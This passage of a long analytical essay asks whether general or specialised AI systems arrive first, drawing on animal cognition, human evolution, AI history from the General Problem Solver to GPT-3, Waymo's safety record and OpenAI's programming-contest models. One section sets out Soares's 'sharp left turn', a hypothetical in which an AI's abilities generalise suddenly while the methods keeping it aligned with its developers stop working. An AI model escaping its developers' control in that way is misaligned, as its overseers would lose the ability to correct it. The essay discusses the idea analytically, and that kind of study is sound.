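Abilities can also correlate across species without sharing a mental mechanism. Street, Navarrete and colleagues (2017), in *Coevolution of cultural intelligence, extended life history, sociality, and brain size*, treat learning from others as one of several traits that evolved together in primates. A species that lives long and in large groups has more time to learn and more companions to learn from, so several abilities could increase together even if each used different parts of the brain. *General Intelligence in Another Primate*,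 a study of cotton-top tamarins, therefore argues for comparing individuals within one species. If the same animals do well on unrelated tasks, a shared mechanism becomes more plausible.

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2016), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, find that studies of rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence in both. They warn that a statistical factor is not yet proof of general intelligence, especially in primates. They favour a model that combines two kinds of specialised skill, or module. Primary modules develop more or less automatically and have fixed content. Secondary modules are learned and become automatic through practice, as reading does in people.

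On this model, narrow-first and general-first development both occur within an animal's lifetime. The animal is born with specialised mechanisms, uses general learning to acquire new skills, and ends up with more specialised mechanisms. The last step resembles Ngo's general-first path. Burkart and colleagues expect the mix of specialised mechanisms and general learning to vary widely between species.

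### A larger brain of the same kind

Brain anatomy gives some support to the idea that people became more capable through scale. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates the number of neurons in a brain by dissolving the tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counting a sample. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a chimpanzee's has about 28 billion. The human number is roughly what one would expect in any primate brain of that size, so she describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain.

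In rodents, neurons tend to become larger as brains do, so each addition of brain tissue brings fewer neurons. Primate brains gain neurons nearly in proportion to their size. Our ancestors inherited this design, which scaled well, and their brains grew larger than those of any other primate. Developers of large AI models similarly hope that making a workable general design bigger will bring many abilities at once.

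The total number of neurons is a poor measure of intelligence. African elephants have about three times as many as people do, nearly all of them in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. Neuron counts also don't show changes in how neurons connect. Our ancestors' brains were already full of specialised mechanisms when they grew, so the growth doesn't show that a general learner could have done as well without those mechanisms.

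### A bundle of specialists

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides doubt that there is much of a general learner to scale up. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, Tooby (2015) argues that a mental program suited to one kind of problem must be bad at others. Brains are tiny compared with the world, so evolution favoured small programs that draw large conclusions from limited information in one domain, such as facial expressions or the movement of objects. He compares these programs to "idiot savants". Adding more of them widens the range of problems a mind can handle, and he thinks no master algorithm could replace them.

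A classic experiment by John Garcia and Robert Koelling demonstrated a specialised learning mechanism in rats. The rats drank flavoured water while lights flashed and a clicker sounded. The researchers then made some rats ill and gave others an electric shock. The rats made ill later avoided the flavour, while the shocked rats avoided water that came with the lights and noise. A completely general learner would have connected either signal with either harm. The rats' bias makes sense for an animal whose illnesses usually come from food.

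Cosmides looked for specialised mechanisms in human reasoning using a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and a rule such as "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". Participants must choose the cards that could break the rule. Fewer than a quarter usually choose correctly. When the rule concerns a social exchange, in which someone may take a benefit only after meeting a requirement, 65 to 80 per cent do. Cosmides and Tooby infer that people have a specialised mechanism for detecting cheats. Other psychologists explain the gap by broader habits of reasoning about permission and obligation, so the result is stronger evidence that content affects reasoning than that a separate mechanism exists.

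Tooby acknowledges that a bundle of programs must also have ways to select the right program for each problem, translate between programs that store information differently, and settle conflicts. When he was climbing a cliff, for example, his fear of falling interfered with his effort to reach safety. Ngo raised the same difficulty about combining Drexler's services. Evolution did solve it, but by selecting whole animals, with all their programs together, over a very long time. Tooby advises AI developers to build more kinds of specialised intelligence and connect them into groups, which would be a narrow-first way to build AI.

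The success of GPT-3 counts against a strict version of his iron law, because one training objective gave the model many abilities. It is less of a problem for a weaker version, because training on varied text could produce many specialised mechanisms inside one model without developers designing them.

### A large toolbox with a simple search

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed an account of intelligence somewhere between a bundle of specialists and one general method. He starts with single-celled organisms, some of which can live in many environments because they make many more kinds of enzymes than they need in any one place. Making the extra enzymes takes resources, but small genetic changes can combine them in new ways. Skeletons have no comparable surplus of bones, and they change much more slowly.

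Hanson suggests that the human brain is general for a similar reason. It has an unusually large set of mental tools, each of which may be highly specialised, and some simple ways to search for useful combinations of them. The search happens through evolution, individual learning and culture, at very different speeds. This would explain why people use less of their brains as they master a task. It would also explain why some people recover well after losing a large part of the brain, since other combinations of tools can do the same work.

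On this account, generality comes from accumulating tools. Machines would improve gradually as developers collected more and better ones, with a few jumps when somebody found an unusually valuable tool or had enough of them to automate an important job. Specialised systems could therefore be very useful long before any collection of tools became general.

Once a general system exists, however, developers might make specialists by cutting it down. Hanson guesses that, for many jobs, they could remove 50 to 90 per cent of a computer emulation of a human brain before performance suffered too much. His figures are speculative, but the idea shows that a general system that came from many narrow tools can still be the starting point for narrow products. Goldfeder and colleagues describe people as specialists, which fits the tools better than the brain as a whole.

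### The jump from chimpanzees to people

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Chimpanzees still live much as other apes do, while people have built cities and visited the Moon. Yudkowsky and others take this as a sign that AI could also improve suddenly. A small change in design, or a modest increase in scale, might take a system from limited competence to general intelligence.

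Whether general intelligence emerges suddenly or gradually affects the length of each stage more than their order. If the change is sudden, specialised systems might dominate until just before a general one overtakes them, with little to observe in between. If it is gradual, partly general systems should be useful for years before a fully general one appears.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, argues that the human case is weak evidence for a sudden jump. Natural selection was not favouring chimpanzees for science, technology or the accumulation of culture, so some simple changes that would have made them much better at these may not have spread. Selection does not favour a trait because it will help distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to the next generation, even if their group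 would gain a lot. Once conditions changed and selection began to favour these skills, they could improve quickly.

AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems useful, so Christiano expects usefulness to improve much more smoothly. He thinks evolution can rapidly change traits that selection has neglected, but changes the traits that selection favours gradually.

Ngo's reply has two parts. He first asks whether there were simple changes that would have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at culture. By culture he means skills such as language, imitation and teaching, and he gives this about a 50 per cent chance. He then compares three explanations of why other animals never developed such skills to a high level:

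| Main reason other animals lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's credence |
|---|---|
| The skills would not help them much without better general and social skills | 40% |
| The skills would help, but selection does not directly favour them | 45% |
| The skills are too complex for them to acquire | 15% |

Only the middle explanation fits Christiano's argument well. For the top row, Ngo cites work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on how reliably animals copy one another. If each attempt to copy a skill succeeds with probability p, the skill lasts for an average of 1/(1 − p) attempts, counting the one that fails. That is 10 when p is 90 per cent, 20 when it is 95 per cent and 100 when it is 99 per cent. Small improvements in copying can therefore greatly increase how much a group retains. If AI has similar thresholds, steady work could still produce an abrupt change in its abilities.

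The explanation in the bottom row would also make jumps more likely, because some skills would become easy to add only after others were in place. Ngo objects to the explanation in the middle row because altruistic behaviour evolved in many species despite similar obstacles, probably by starting among relatives. He still considers it the most likely, because he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of artificial selection could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

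Ngo also gives only a 30 per cent chance that developers will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement to their AIs. Researchers largely dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*, for example, and Ngo doubts that anyone who had never seen culture would have predicted its value to chimpanzees. If developers adopt an overlooked idea only when computing power is plentiful, it may have a larger effect than it would have had earlier.

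Developers may also be unable to train directly for what they want. They might instead train a system on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that its skills carry over, as happened with GPT-3. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* similarly argues that AI researchers mostly use many narrow substitutes for intelligence because they have no good measure of intelligence itself. The essay also argues that evolution moves in small steps, so any rapid gain in ability suggests that small changes in design can have large effects. It presents this as weak evidence for sudden progress in AI.

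A reader of that essay replies that selection for general intelligence may have begun only very late, in which case progress could have been continuous from then on but fast by evolutionary standards. This seems a fair limit on the evidence from human evolution, which makes a sudden jump in AI easier to imagine but does not show how likely one is. Ngo says that examining the argument moved him only slightly towards expecting very fast progress.

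### The sharp left turn

Soares describes a more dangerous kind of jump, the "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly become much more general while the methods that kept its behaviour in line with its developers' wishes stop working. In the comparison with evolution, natural selection slowly produced human brains, and people then learned and invented far faster than selection could change them. People also use their abilities for ends other than leaving descendants, for instance when they use contraception. Training might similarly produce an AI whose own learning soon outpaces the training process.

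Quintin Pope, a critic of this argument, thinks the human jump had a specific cause that AI development lacks. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all it learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes are passed on. Suppose a brain makes two small adjustments per second and a generation lasts 20 years. Each brain then makes about 1.2 billion adjustments for every step evolution takes. If culture preserves even one ten-thousandth of what people learn, knowledge still accumulates about 100,000 times as fast as it does through genes.

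According to Pope, culture preserved learning that had been lost when individuals died, and brains did not have to become suddenly more general. Evolution in effect trained billions of learners and threw each one away, whereas AI developers put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep the result. Developers do not waste learning on the same scale, so he sees no similar store of lost learning for an AI to recover.

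The main weakness in Pope's account is that other animals also pass on what they learn. Young lions watch adults hunt, for example, but lions have not developed a civilisation. One answer is that each human generation can pass on more than it received, whereas a lion's knowledge stays roughly constant from one generation to the next. Language helps because a person can explain how to escape a lion to someone who has never met one. But this does not explain why only humans came to accumulate knowledge in this way. Rival explanations include larger groups, competition in understanding and manipulating others, and selection for less aggressive behaviour.

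Pope does not rule out fast progress in AI. He thinks it could come from AI systems that do AI research or improve their own training data, and he would judge these possibilities on evidence about AI. A system that kept learning after its release and shared the results with all its copies would also be closer to the human case. Even if Pope is wrong about culture, he seems right that an argument from evolution needs a cause that also works in AI.

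### Where the comparison with AI holds

The researcher Anson Ho distinguishes three levels at which to compare the evolution of intelligence with the development of AI. The outer algorithm is the process that produces a learner, such as natural selection or the training of a model. The inner algorithm is what the resulting brain or model does, including how it learns. The effects are what happens in the world as a result.

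Natural selection and AI training are fairly similar in broad outline. Both make many small changes and keep those that improve a result, and neither needs anyone to understand the product in detail. Evolution therefore proves that such a process can reach general intelligence, though not that general intelligence is the easiest thing for it to reach.

Researchers disagree about what pre-training corresponds to at the inner level. It supplies the abilities that later training builds on, as evolution does, but it also teaches the model particular facts, as childhood does. Ngo's argument holds either way, since both evolution and childhood come before a person's job. The choice matters much more for claims about an inner learner outpacing the process that created it.

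The comparison with human evolution is weakest when used to predict AI's effects on the world. Humans came to dominate other species over thousands of years, using hands, language and large groups. An AI enters an economy that already has tools and institutions, and people can do what it can't. Ngo notes that an AI can be valuable without being good at every part of a job, whereas an animal has to be well-rounded to survive.

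That difference affects which kind of system comes first. Evolution could never have produced anything as narrow as Deep Blue, because an animal that could only play chess would starve. Animals have to do many things to survive and reproduce, but a developer can select a system for its skill at a single game. The absence of extremely narrow animals is therefore no reason to expect narrow AI to arrive after general AI. Developers can also take routes towards generality that were closed to evolution. Brains consume a lot of energy, and *The lemur baseline* explains that biologists assume larger ones must bring compensating benefits. Each increase in size has to bring those benefits fairly soon, whereas investors can fund a general system for years before it earns anything.

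Genes add a bottleneck that AI doesn't have. The human genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes of data. A brain has at least 100 trillion connections, so genes can't specify them one by one. They have to pass on a compact plan and leave much of the detail to learning. This limit favours general learning over a large stock of inherited skills. Developers, by contrast, can copy every number in a trained model and store as many specialised models as they like. The human example may therefore make general learning look more necessary to a successful mind than it is.

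Human writing, however, makes a general-first path easier for AI than it was for animals. Our ancestors had to develop language and accumulate knowledge before anyone could learn from a library. A language model can learn from that writing from the start, so it can become broadly competent without the long series of specialised adaptations that came before human thought. This also helps explain why a model may write a good essay long before a robot can tidy a kitchen, as Moravec's paradox would suggest.

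Any species that discusses the origin of general intelligence must already have it, however unlikely its history was, so our own existence is weak evidence of how often evolution would produce such a mind. Carl Shulman and Bostrom point out that this is less of a problem for abilities that evolved several times. Complex learning in ravens, monkeys and apes is therefore better evidence than the human case that a blind search can produce moderately general intelligence. The further step to science and advanced technology has occurred in only one species, so we cannot tell whether it usually follows from broad learning, one specialised social skill or a long accumulation of narrow tools.

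## The record of AI development since the 1950s

Researchers have built general methods since the 1950s, but until about 2020 nearly every AI system that performed well was a specialist. The method behind a system can be much broader than the finished system, as several well-known examples illustrate:

| System | Was the method general? | Was the finished system general? |
|---|---|---|
| General Problem Solver (1957) | Yes, for small puzzles with clear rules | Only after a person described each new puzzle to it |
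| Expert systems (1970s and 1980s) | Partly, since one reasoning program could use different sets of rules | No |
| Deep Blue (1997) | No | No |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Yes, for board games | No |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Yes | Yes, though weak at many tasks |

### From general puzzle-solving to expert rules

AI research began with general ambitions. As Shadbolt recounts in *From So Simple a Beginning* (2022), the organisers of the 1956 workshop that gave the field its name conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

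Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver in that spirit. The program compared the current state of a problem with the goal, picked a difference and searched for an operation that would reduce it. If the operation wasn't possible yet, making it possible became a smaller problem to solve first. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, the player moves a stack of discs to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The program would aim to move the largest disc, find smaller ones on top of it and work on clearing those.

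The same procedure could handle logic exercises and river-crossing puzzles, but it stalled on harder problems. For each problem, people had to describe the objects, the operations, and which differences each operation reduced, and this was often the difficult part. The number of possible sequences of operations also grew too fast to search. With ten options at every step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of twenty steps. The program learned nothing from one puzzle that it could use on the next.

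Progress on the wider ambitions was slow, which hurt funding. The US defence research agency DARPA cut its support for AI in the 1970s, and in 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill called for a virtual halt to AI research in Britain. According to Shadbolt, funding took a decade to recover.

The field recovered with expert systems, whose builders gave up breadth for knowledge. They asked specialists what they knew and wrote the answers down as rules. One rule might classify a patient's white blood cell count as low if it was under 2,500, and another would use that conclusion in a diagnosis. A reasoning program then chained the rules together, either forwards from known facts or backwards from a possible diagnosis to the facts that would support it.

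In the 1970s, Stanford researchers built MYCIN, a program that used a set of rules to diagnose bacterial infections. Its developers later removed the rules about infections and kept the reasoning program, which researchers then supplied with rules about other subjects, such as lung disease. Each finished system still covered only one subject.

Businesses used expert systems in medicine, aerospace, manufacturing and logistics, and Japanese, European and American funding agencies invested heavily. But large sets of rules were difficult to maintain, expectations had risen too high, and enthusiasm collapsed again. The rules also did not produce general intelligence. The Cyc project, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, tried to achieve it by having people write down millions of pieces of common-sense knowledge, but it has not produced a broadly capable system.

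This failure is evidence against one version of the narrow-first path, in which developers build generality by collecting hand-written expertise. It is weaker evidence about collections of learned skills, which neither MYCIN nor Cyc had.

### Champions at one game

Deep Blue could evaluate 100 to 200 million chess positions per second. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) explains that IBM's engineers programmed in a framework for chess strategy, and that the machine also analysed many human games. Almost none of this was useful outside chess. Shadbolt recalls that some people nevertheless took the victory over Kasparov as a sign that general AI was close. The mistake was natural, because people who are very good at chess usually have many other abilities.

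IBM's Watson seemed broader because in 2011 it beat the best human players of *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show with clues on almost any subject and plenty of wordplay. Answering those clues was still only one kind of task. IBM then tried to apply Watson to medicine, but this produced assistants for routine tasks rather than replacements for accomplished doctors. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had worked with the Watson team, told Quanta that quiz questions need little common sense and that understanding a medical article is much harder.

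DeepMind's Go programs made the method more general step by step:

- AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first studied millions of positions from human games.
- AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and random moves. It learned by playing against itself and then beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none.
- AlphaZero used the same approach for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It beat the best specialised programs at all three.

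DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, however, so its one method produced three specialists.

The method also depended on unusual conditions. A program playing a copy of itself always faces an equal opponent, so it gets immediate and useful feedback on any change in strategy. It needs a perfect simulation of its world and a clear score, which games provide. Chelsea Finn, then a robotics researcher at Berkeley, pointed out in 2018 that simulations could teach a robot arm basic physics but not the details of touching surfaces, so a task like screwing on a bottle cap also needed real-world practice.

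DeepMind also trained broader game-playing systems, such as IMPALA, which learned 57 Atari games and 30 three-dimensional levels. Training on one game seemed to help it with others. Reinforcement learning in increasingly varied environments was therefore a possible route to general systems, similar to the training Ngo later imagined for a future AI chief executive. However, the first broadly useful systems were trained on text.

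### Breadth from predicting text

GPT-3 was the first system in this sequence that could attempt a wide range of tasks without its developers preparing it for each one. A user could write a few examples of a task, such as English sentences with their French translations, and GPT-3 would continue the pattern. The user could then switch it from translation to summarising without adjusting any of its 175 billion parameters, or internal numbers. GPT-2 could already do some of this, but less reliably.

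Training GPT-3 cost millions of dollars and depended on the enormous amount of text that the web had made available to machines. Shadbolt considers the previous two decades of AI progress inconceivable without such data, and notes that a shortage of data limited the field for the first half of its history.

GPT-3 drew on ideas from specialised research, but its developers did not build it by extending a superhuman specialist system such as Deep Blue or AlphaZero. Its basic design, the transformer, came from a 2017 Google paper whose main experiments were in machine translation. Developers of language models later borrowed reinforcement learning from work on games and robots. Narrow projects therefore contributed a great deal to general AI, but mostly through what researchers learned about which methods worked, rather than through systems that could be extended into general ones.

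### How developers make frontier models

Developers of frontier models in 2025 and 2026 first pre-train a model to predict text. They then turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train it on specific tasks, such as fixing software bugs, solving mathematics problems and finding information with a search tool.

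One common form of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model tries a problem 16 times and succeeds 4 times. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average score is 0.25. The algorithm makes the steps in each correct attempt more likely, because it scored 0.75 above the average, and the steps in each wrong attempt less likely, because it scored 0.25 below.

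If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. An untrained network would produce gibberish and fail every time. Pre-training gives the model enough knowledge to succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning can then build on those successes. AlphaZero did not need pre-training because a game between two equally weak players still usually has a winner.

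The gains from this last stage can be large. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in January 2025 that reinforcement learning alone had raised a pre-trained model's score on a difficult mathematics contest from about 16 to 71 per cent.

This hybrid approach is general-first in construction because developers rely on a model's breadth to train its specialised skills. But if most of the model's useful ability came from the tasks chosen for the last stage of training, and little of it carried over to other tasks, "general-first" would describe the order of training but not the source of the ability.

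### Sutton's bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton tries to explain this history. He argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their systems, which is satisfying and helps in the short run, but progress eventually levels off. The breakthrough then comes from a general method, usually search or learning, that can use far more computing power. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

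The growth in hardware used for board games fits his account. According to Shadbolt, Deep Blue performed 11 billion arithmetic operations per second, while the processors behind the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee performed about 11.5 million billion, roughly a million times as many. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Quanta that the leading game programs used decades-old strategies with more computation.

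The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton that AI still depended on human ingenuity. Image-recognition networks work well partly because their designers built in the assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in a picture. People also choose each network's data and design. Brooks doubted, too, that computing power could keep growing so cheaply. The machine learning researcher Max Welling argued that built-in knowledge matters less when data are plentiful and more when they are scarce, which would explain why Sutton's lesson holds so well for games in which a computer can generate data by playing against itself.

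Driverless cars offer evidence for both sides. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by Alphabet's driverless taxi company Waymo, describes how the industry began with many small modules, including one that detected pedestrians, another that tracked cars and another that watched traffic lights. This became impossible to maintain, so Waymo moved to fewer, larger models that learn from data what is relevant, as Sutton would have predicted. But Waymo has kept detailed maps, laser sensors and a separate safety check based on physics and traffic laws. It also rejects the purest version of learning, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands, because nobody could tell how such a network reached its decisions.

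AlphaZero is one of the best examples of Sutton's "bitter lesson", yet each of its trained networks plays only one game. Sutton's argument therefore counts against hand-written expertise but not against specialised systems. It favours general-first development only if training on many subjects at once is the best way to use more computing power, as it has been with text.

### How slowly specialists passed people

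Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, reports that AI took about four decades to go from beginner level to beating the best human in chess, and about two decades in backgammon. Machine translation and driving also seemed to be moving through the human range gradually. The clearest exceptions were easy or very narrow problems, such as arithmetic.

Grace infers that general AI might also need considerable time to get from a minimum-wage worker's level to an AI researcher's. If skills pass through the human range slowly and at different times, combining them should not make overall progress much faster. She also sees no clear reason why a more general method should progress faster than narrow ones.

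She cautions that her best examples are all games, so they may all be exceptions for the same reason. Progress in chess may also have come mostly from better hardware, and each doubling of hardware adds only 30 to 60 points to a chess program's Elo rating. A player with a 200-point Elo lead can expect to score about three-quarters of the points in a match. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase in hardware, would add only 300 to 600 Elo points.

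Human brains might gain much more from size. Grace uses a correlation of about one third between brain size and intelligence. A standard deviation of brain size is about 10 per cent, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations, which would correspond to roughly two standard deviations of intelligence. She then guesses how much intelligence matters in chess and estimates a gain of about 300 Elo points per doubling. She calls the correlations problematic, and differences between living people may be a poor guide to a brain twice the usual size. But if the estimate is roughly right, an AI that resembled human intelligence could cross the human range much faster than chess programs did.

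A reader of Grace's article raises a different problem, which is that the gap between a beginner and a chess champion includes years of practice, so it doesn't measure differences in general intelligence. The reader compares this to a language model before and after extra training on British history. Two decades of AI progress might separate the two versions, but that gap would show the value of the extra training. Measuring general progress would require varying the quality of pre-training while keeping the extra training the same.

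General models have since improved faster than Grace's examples suggest. Between 2020 and late 2026, they seem to have risen on Morris and colleagues' scale from at most the level of an unskilled person to about that of the median skilled adult. Spending on computing power also rose enormously over the same period, so generality may not explain all of the improvement. Even so, the slow progress of chess programs is a poor guide to how long general systems will stay near human level.

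If a specialised system takes decades to surpass people in some field, a general system could overtake it before then.

### Driverless cars in 2026

Driving is the best current test of a specialised system in the physical world. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By 2026 it had more than 4,000 cars in 15 American cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. By that year it was also providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

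In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same places from 2021 to 2024. Driverless car companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while people often don't report real crashes. To make the records comparable, the researchers removed duplicates and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent below the human rate, which implies that human drivers would have had about 200. Crashes with injuries were 81 per cent less common.

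Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, though the sample there was small. The study, *Rise of the machines*, limits its results to the driverless vehicles it examined.

Waymo's own figures cover more driving, 271 million miles up to June 2026, and show 82 per cent fewer injury crashes and 95 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. They apply to city streets and depend on how the company estimates that human benchmark. Some critics argue that comparing new cars full of expensive sensors with an average fleet, which includes old cars and distracted drivers, mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that combined safety figures can serve as publicity and draw attention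 away from rare situations, traffic jams and minor incidents.

The cars also make mistakes that a careful driver would avoid. Smart Cities Dive mentions Waymo vehicles driving into flooded streets, passing stopped school buses and getting in the way of emergency vehicles. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates that Waymo's remote staff helped cars in California about 162,000 times in the third quarter of that year, or about four times per 100 rides.

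Waymo's cars therefore appear safer than the average human driver in the areas they serve, and the independent study makes this finding more credible. They have not yet been shown to be better than the best human drivers, and no car can drive itself everywhere people can drive.

These specialised systems now rely partly on general AI. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model with two parts that interpret the scene. The fast part combines data from cameras, lasers and radar. The slower part is built from Gemini, Google's general model, and trained further on Waymo's driving data. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, the slower part can recognise the danger and prompt the car to turn around. The full models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them and improves their driving with reinforcement learning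 in simulation.

Waymo (2026) also built its simulator from a general model, adapting Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional worlds. This lets Waymo simulate events it could almost never record on the road, such as meeting a tornado or an elephant.

### Past forecasts and what happened

In 2020, Ngo predicted that task-based training would produce superhuman driving well before the generalisation-based approach did. He was largely right, at least if "superhuman" means safer than the average driver. Waymo finds general vision-language models too slow to control a car and too weak at spatial reasoning to drive on their own. But Gemini's role means that Waymo's latest cars are no longer purely task-based, so the earlier years provide the strongest evidence for his view.

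His other claim was only that the task-based approach might automate most of the work in medicine, law and mathematics. Networks trained on hundreds of thousands of images can classify skin lesions as well as leading specialists, which is the kind of success he meant. But diagnosis from images is a small part of medicine, and no system, task-based or general, has automated most of the work in medicine or law. In mathematics, general language models trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers have become the most useful systems for a wide range of problems. These models don't fit well into his division between the two approaches, because their developers combined both.

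Ngo writes in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, a collection of comments on his report, that he would be surprised if a language model could write good code and do good mathematics before anyone built an "agentic AGI", meaning a general system that pursues goals in the world. He would once have been much more surprised. People had thought that playing chess would require full human intelligence, and he thinks most researchers expected StarCraft and grammatical language to need more breakthroughs than they did.

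AI development has roughly followed the order Ngo thought unlikely. Language models were writing useful code by 2023, when they still worked poorly as agents. In 2025, general models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Developers have since trained such models to carry out long tasks. Someone who already counts them as agentic AGI could say that the gap was short, but the order would be the same.

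In the same comments, Ngo also describes a system that first learns language, then mathematics, then other kinds of information. He thought such training might put only weak pressure on the system to become an agent. The sequence he described was closer to what happened than his expectation about code was.

Yudkowsky had less reason to be surprised, because he had allowed for extraordinary ability in mathematics well before the most dangerous kind of general AI. In his exchange with Ngo, he accepted that a system could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, before AI destroys the world. He put designing molecular machines in a different class, because that ability would give a system a direct way to change the world.

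In 2022, Shadbolt wrote that general AI was unlikely "any time soon" and described existing systems as built for single tasks. He gave no date or test, so his forecast is hard to check. His description of existing systems quickly became outdated, because ChatGPT appeared later that year and people were soon using it for a wide range of work. He was probably wrong if general AI means performing well on many tasks. But he also associated general intelligence with a body, purposes of its own and self-awareness. No current system clearly has all of these, so a reader who shares that definition can still agree with him.

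In an older online debate, one participant argued that general AI was more likely to grow out of a working driverless car than out of an academic programme, because a car operates in a complicated world and its makers would keep finding reasons to improve its judgement. An opponent objected that adding separate modules for walking, stacking objects and playing the guitar would not help the machine hold a conversation.

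The opponent has been right so far, since general systems came from training on text and driverless cars have remained specialized. The original argument was correct that driving would eventually require a wider understanding of the world, because a car may have to interpret a police officer's hand signals or a burning vehicle. Waymo got much of that understanding from a general model that it adapted for driving.

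### Where specialised systems still lead

Specialised systems still lead in several fields in late 2026. They include the strongest chess and Go programs, the driverless cars in commercial service, the leading systems for predicting protein structures and the best AI weather models.

In these fields, the most useful data are game positions, sensor readings, molecular structures or atmospheric measurements, which ordinary text describes poorly. There is usually a clear measure of success. Speed often matters too, and a large language model doesn't have time to reason at length when a child runs into the road.

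A lead like this can disappear, and people are often too confident about what AI can't do. In early 2018, Quanta described beating top StarCraft II players as beyond the reach of AI. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level the following year. A general model can also use a specialised program as a tool, for instance by getting the best move from a chess engine, and so benefit from the program's greater skill without matching it.

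### One history and the money behind it

This record contains very few independent cases, so it does not prove that general systems will come first from now on. Strong general systems have emerged from one line of research. Several companies have built them, but they used similar network designs, similar hardware and much of the same text from the web, so their successes are more like repeats of one experiment than separate trials. The specialised successes overlap too. AlphaGo, AlphaStar and AlphaFold all came from DeepMind, and Waymo, which shares DeepMind's parent company, now relies on two of Google's general models.

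Funding makes the cases even less independent. Investors and governments backed expert systems while they were selling and withdrew when they disappointed. After GPT-3 and ChatGPT, money moved to large language models, and researchers, computing power and data moved with it. That shift is partly why there have been few other routes to general AI since. Nobody knows how far AlphaZero's successors, or a large collection of learned specialists, would have got with the same resources.

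The failures are somewhat more informative, because some of them happened despite generous funding. Expert systems attracted large investments in several countries but did not grow into general AI, and Watson failed in medicine although IBM had strong commercial reasons to make it succeed. Both cases are evidence against expecting a specialist system to become general simply because its owners want to extend it. They are weaker evidence against a narrow-first path in which specialist systems stay narrow but become dangerous in their own fields. Investors could shift money towards that path quickly if systems for drug design or AI research began to earn more than broad assistants.

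## Specialised and general models compared on the same tasks

The history of AI doesn't show whether specialised or general systems are better, because their results also depended on how much money was spent on each. Comparing them on the same tests is more informative, although few of these comparisons were made under equal conditions. In programming, mathematics, finance and medicine, a specialised system often leads until a newer general model overtakes it. In chess, protein structure prediction and weather forecasting, specialised systems have kept their lead.

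### Programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three of the company's language models. The first, o1, is a general model that learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The second, o1-ioi, is a version of o1 that OpenAI specialised for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The third, o3, is a later general model.

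To make o1-ioi, OpenAI continued o1's reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems. Its engineers also designed a procedure for choosing which answers to submit:

1. They split each contest problem into subtasks, which earn points separately.
2. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
3. The model also wrote test inputs, and software grouped together the programs that gave identical outputs on all of them.
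4. The software ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

OpenAI dropped nearly all of this for o3. It gave the model each problem whole, sampled about 1,000 programs and submitted the 50 that took the most computation to generate.

| System | Rating on Codeforces, a contest website | IOI 2024 score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 | not given |
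| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1,807 | 156 (submissions picked at random) |
| o1-ioi, with the full selection procedure | 2,214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2,724 | 395.64 |

The gold medal threshold was about 360. Specialisation clearly helped, since o1-ioi finished 541 rating points above o1, with 407 of those points coming from the selection procedure and 134 from the extra training. The general o3 finished 510 points above o1-ioi. It had also learned to do part of what the engineers had designed by hand. When an answer was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second, slow but simple program and compared the two programs' outputs.

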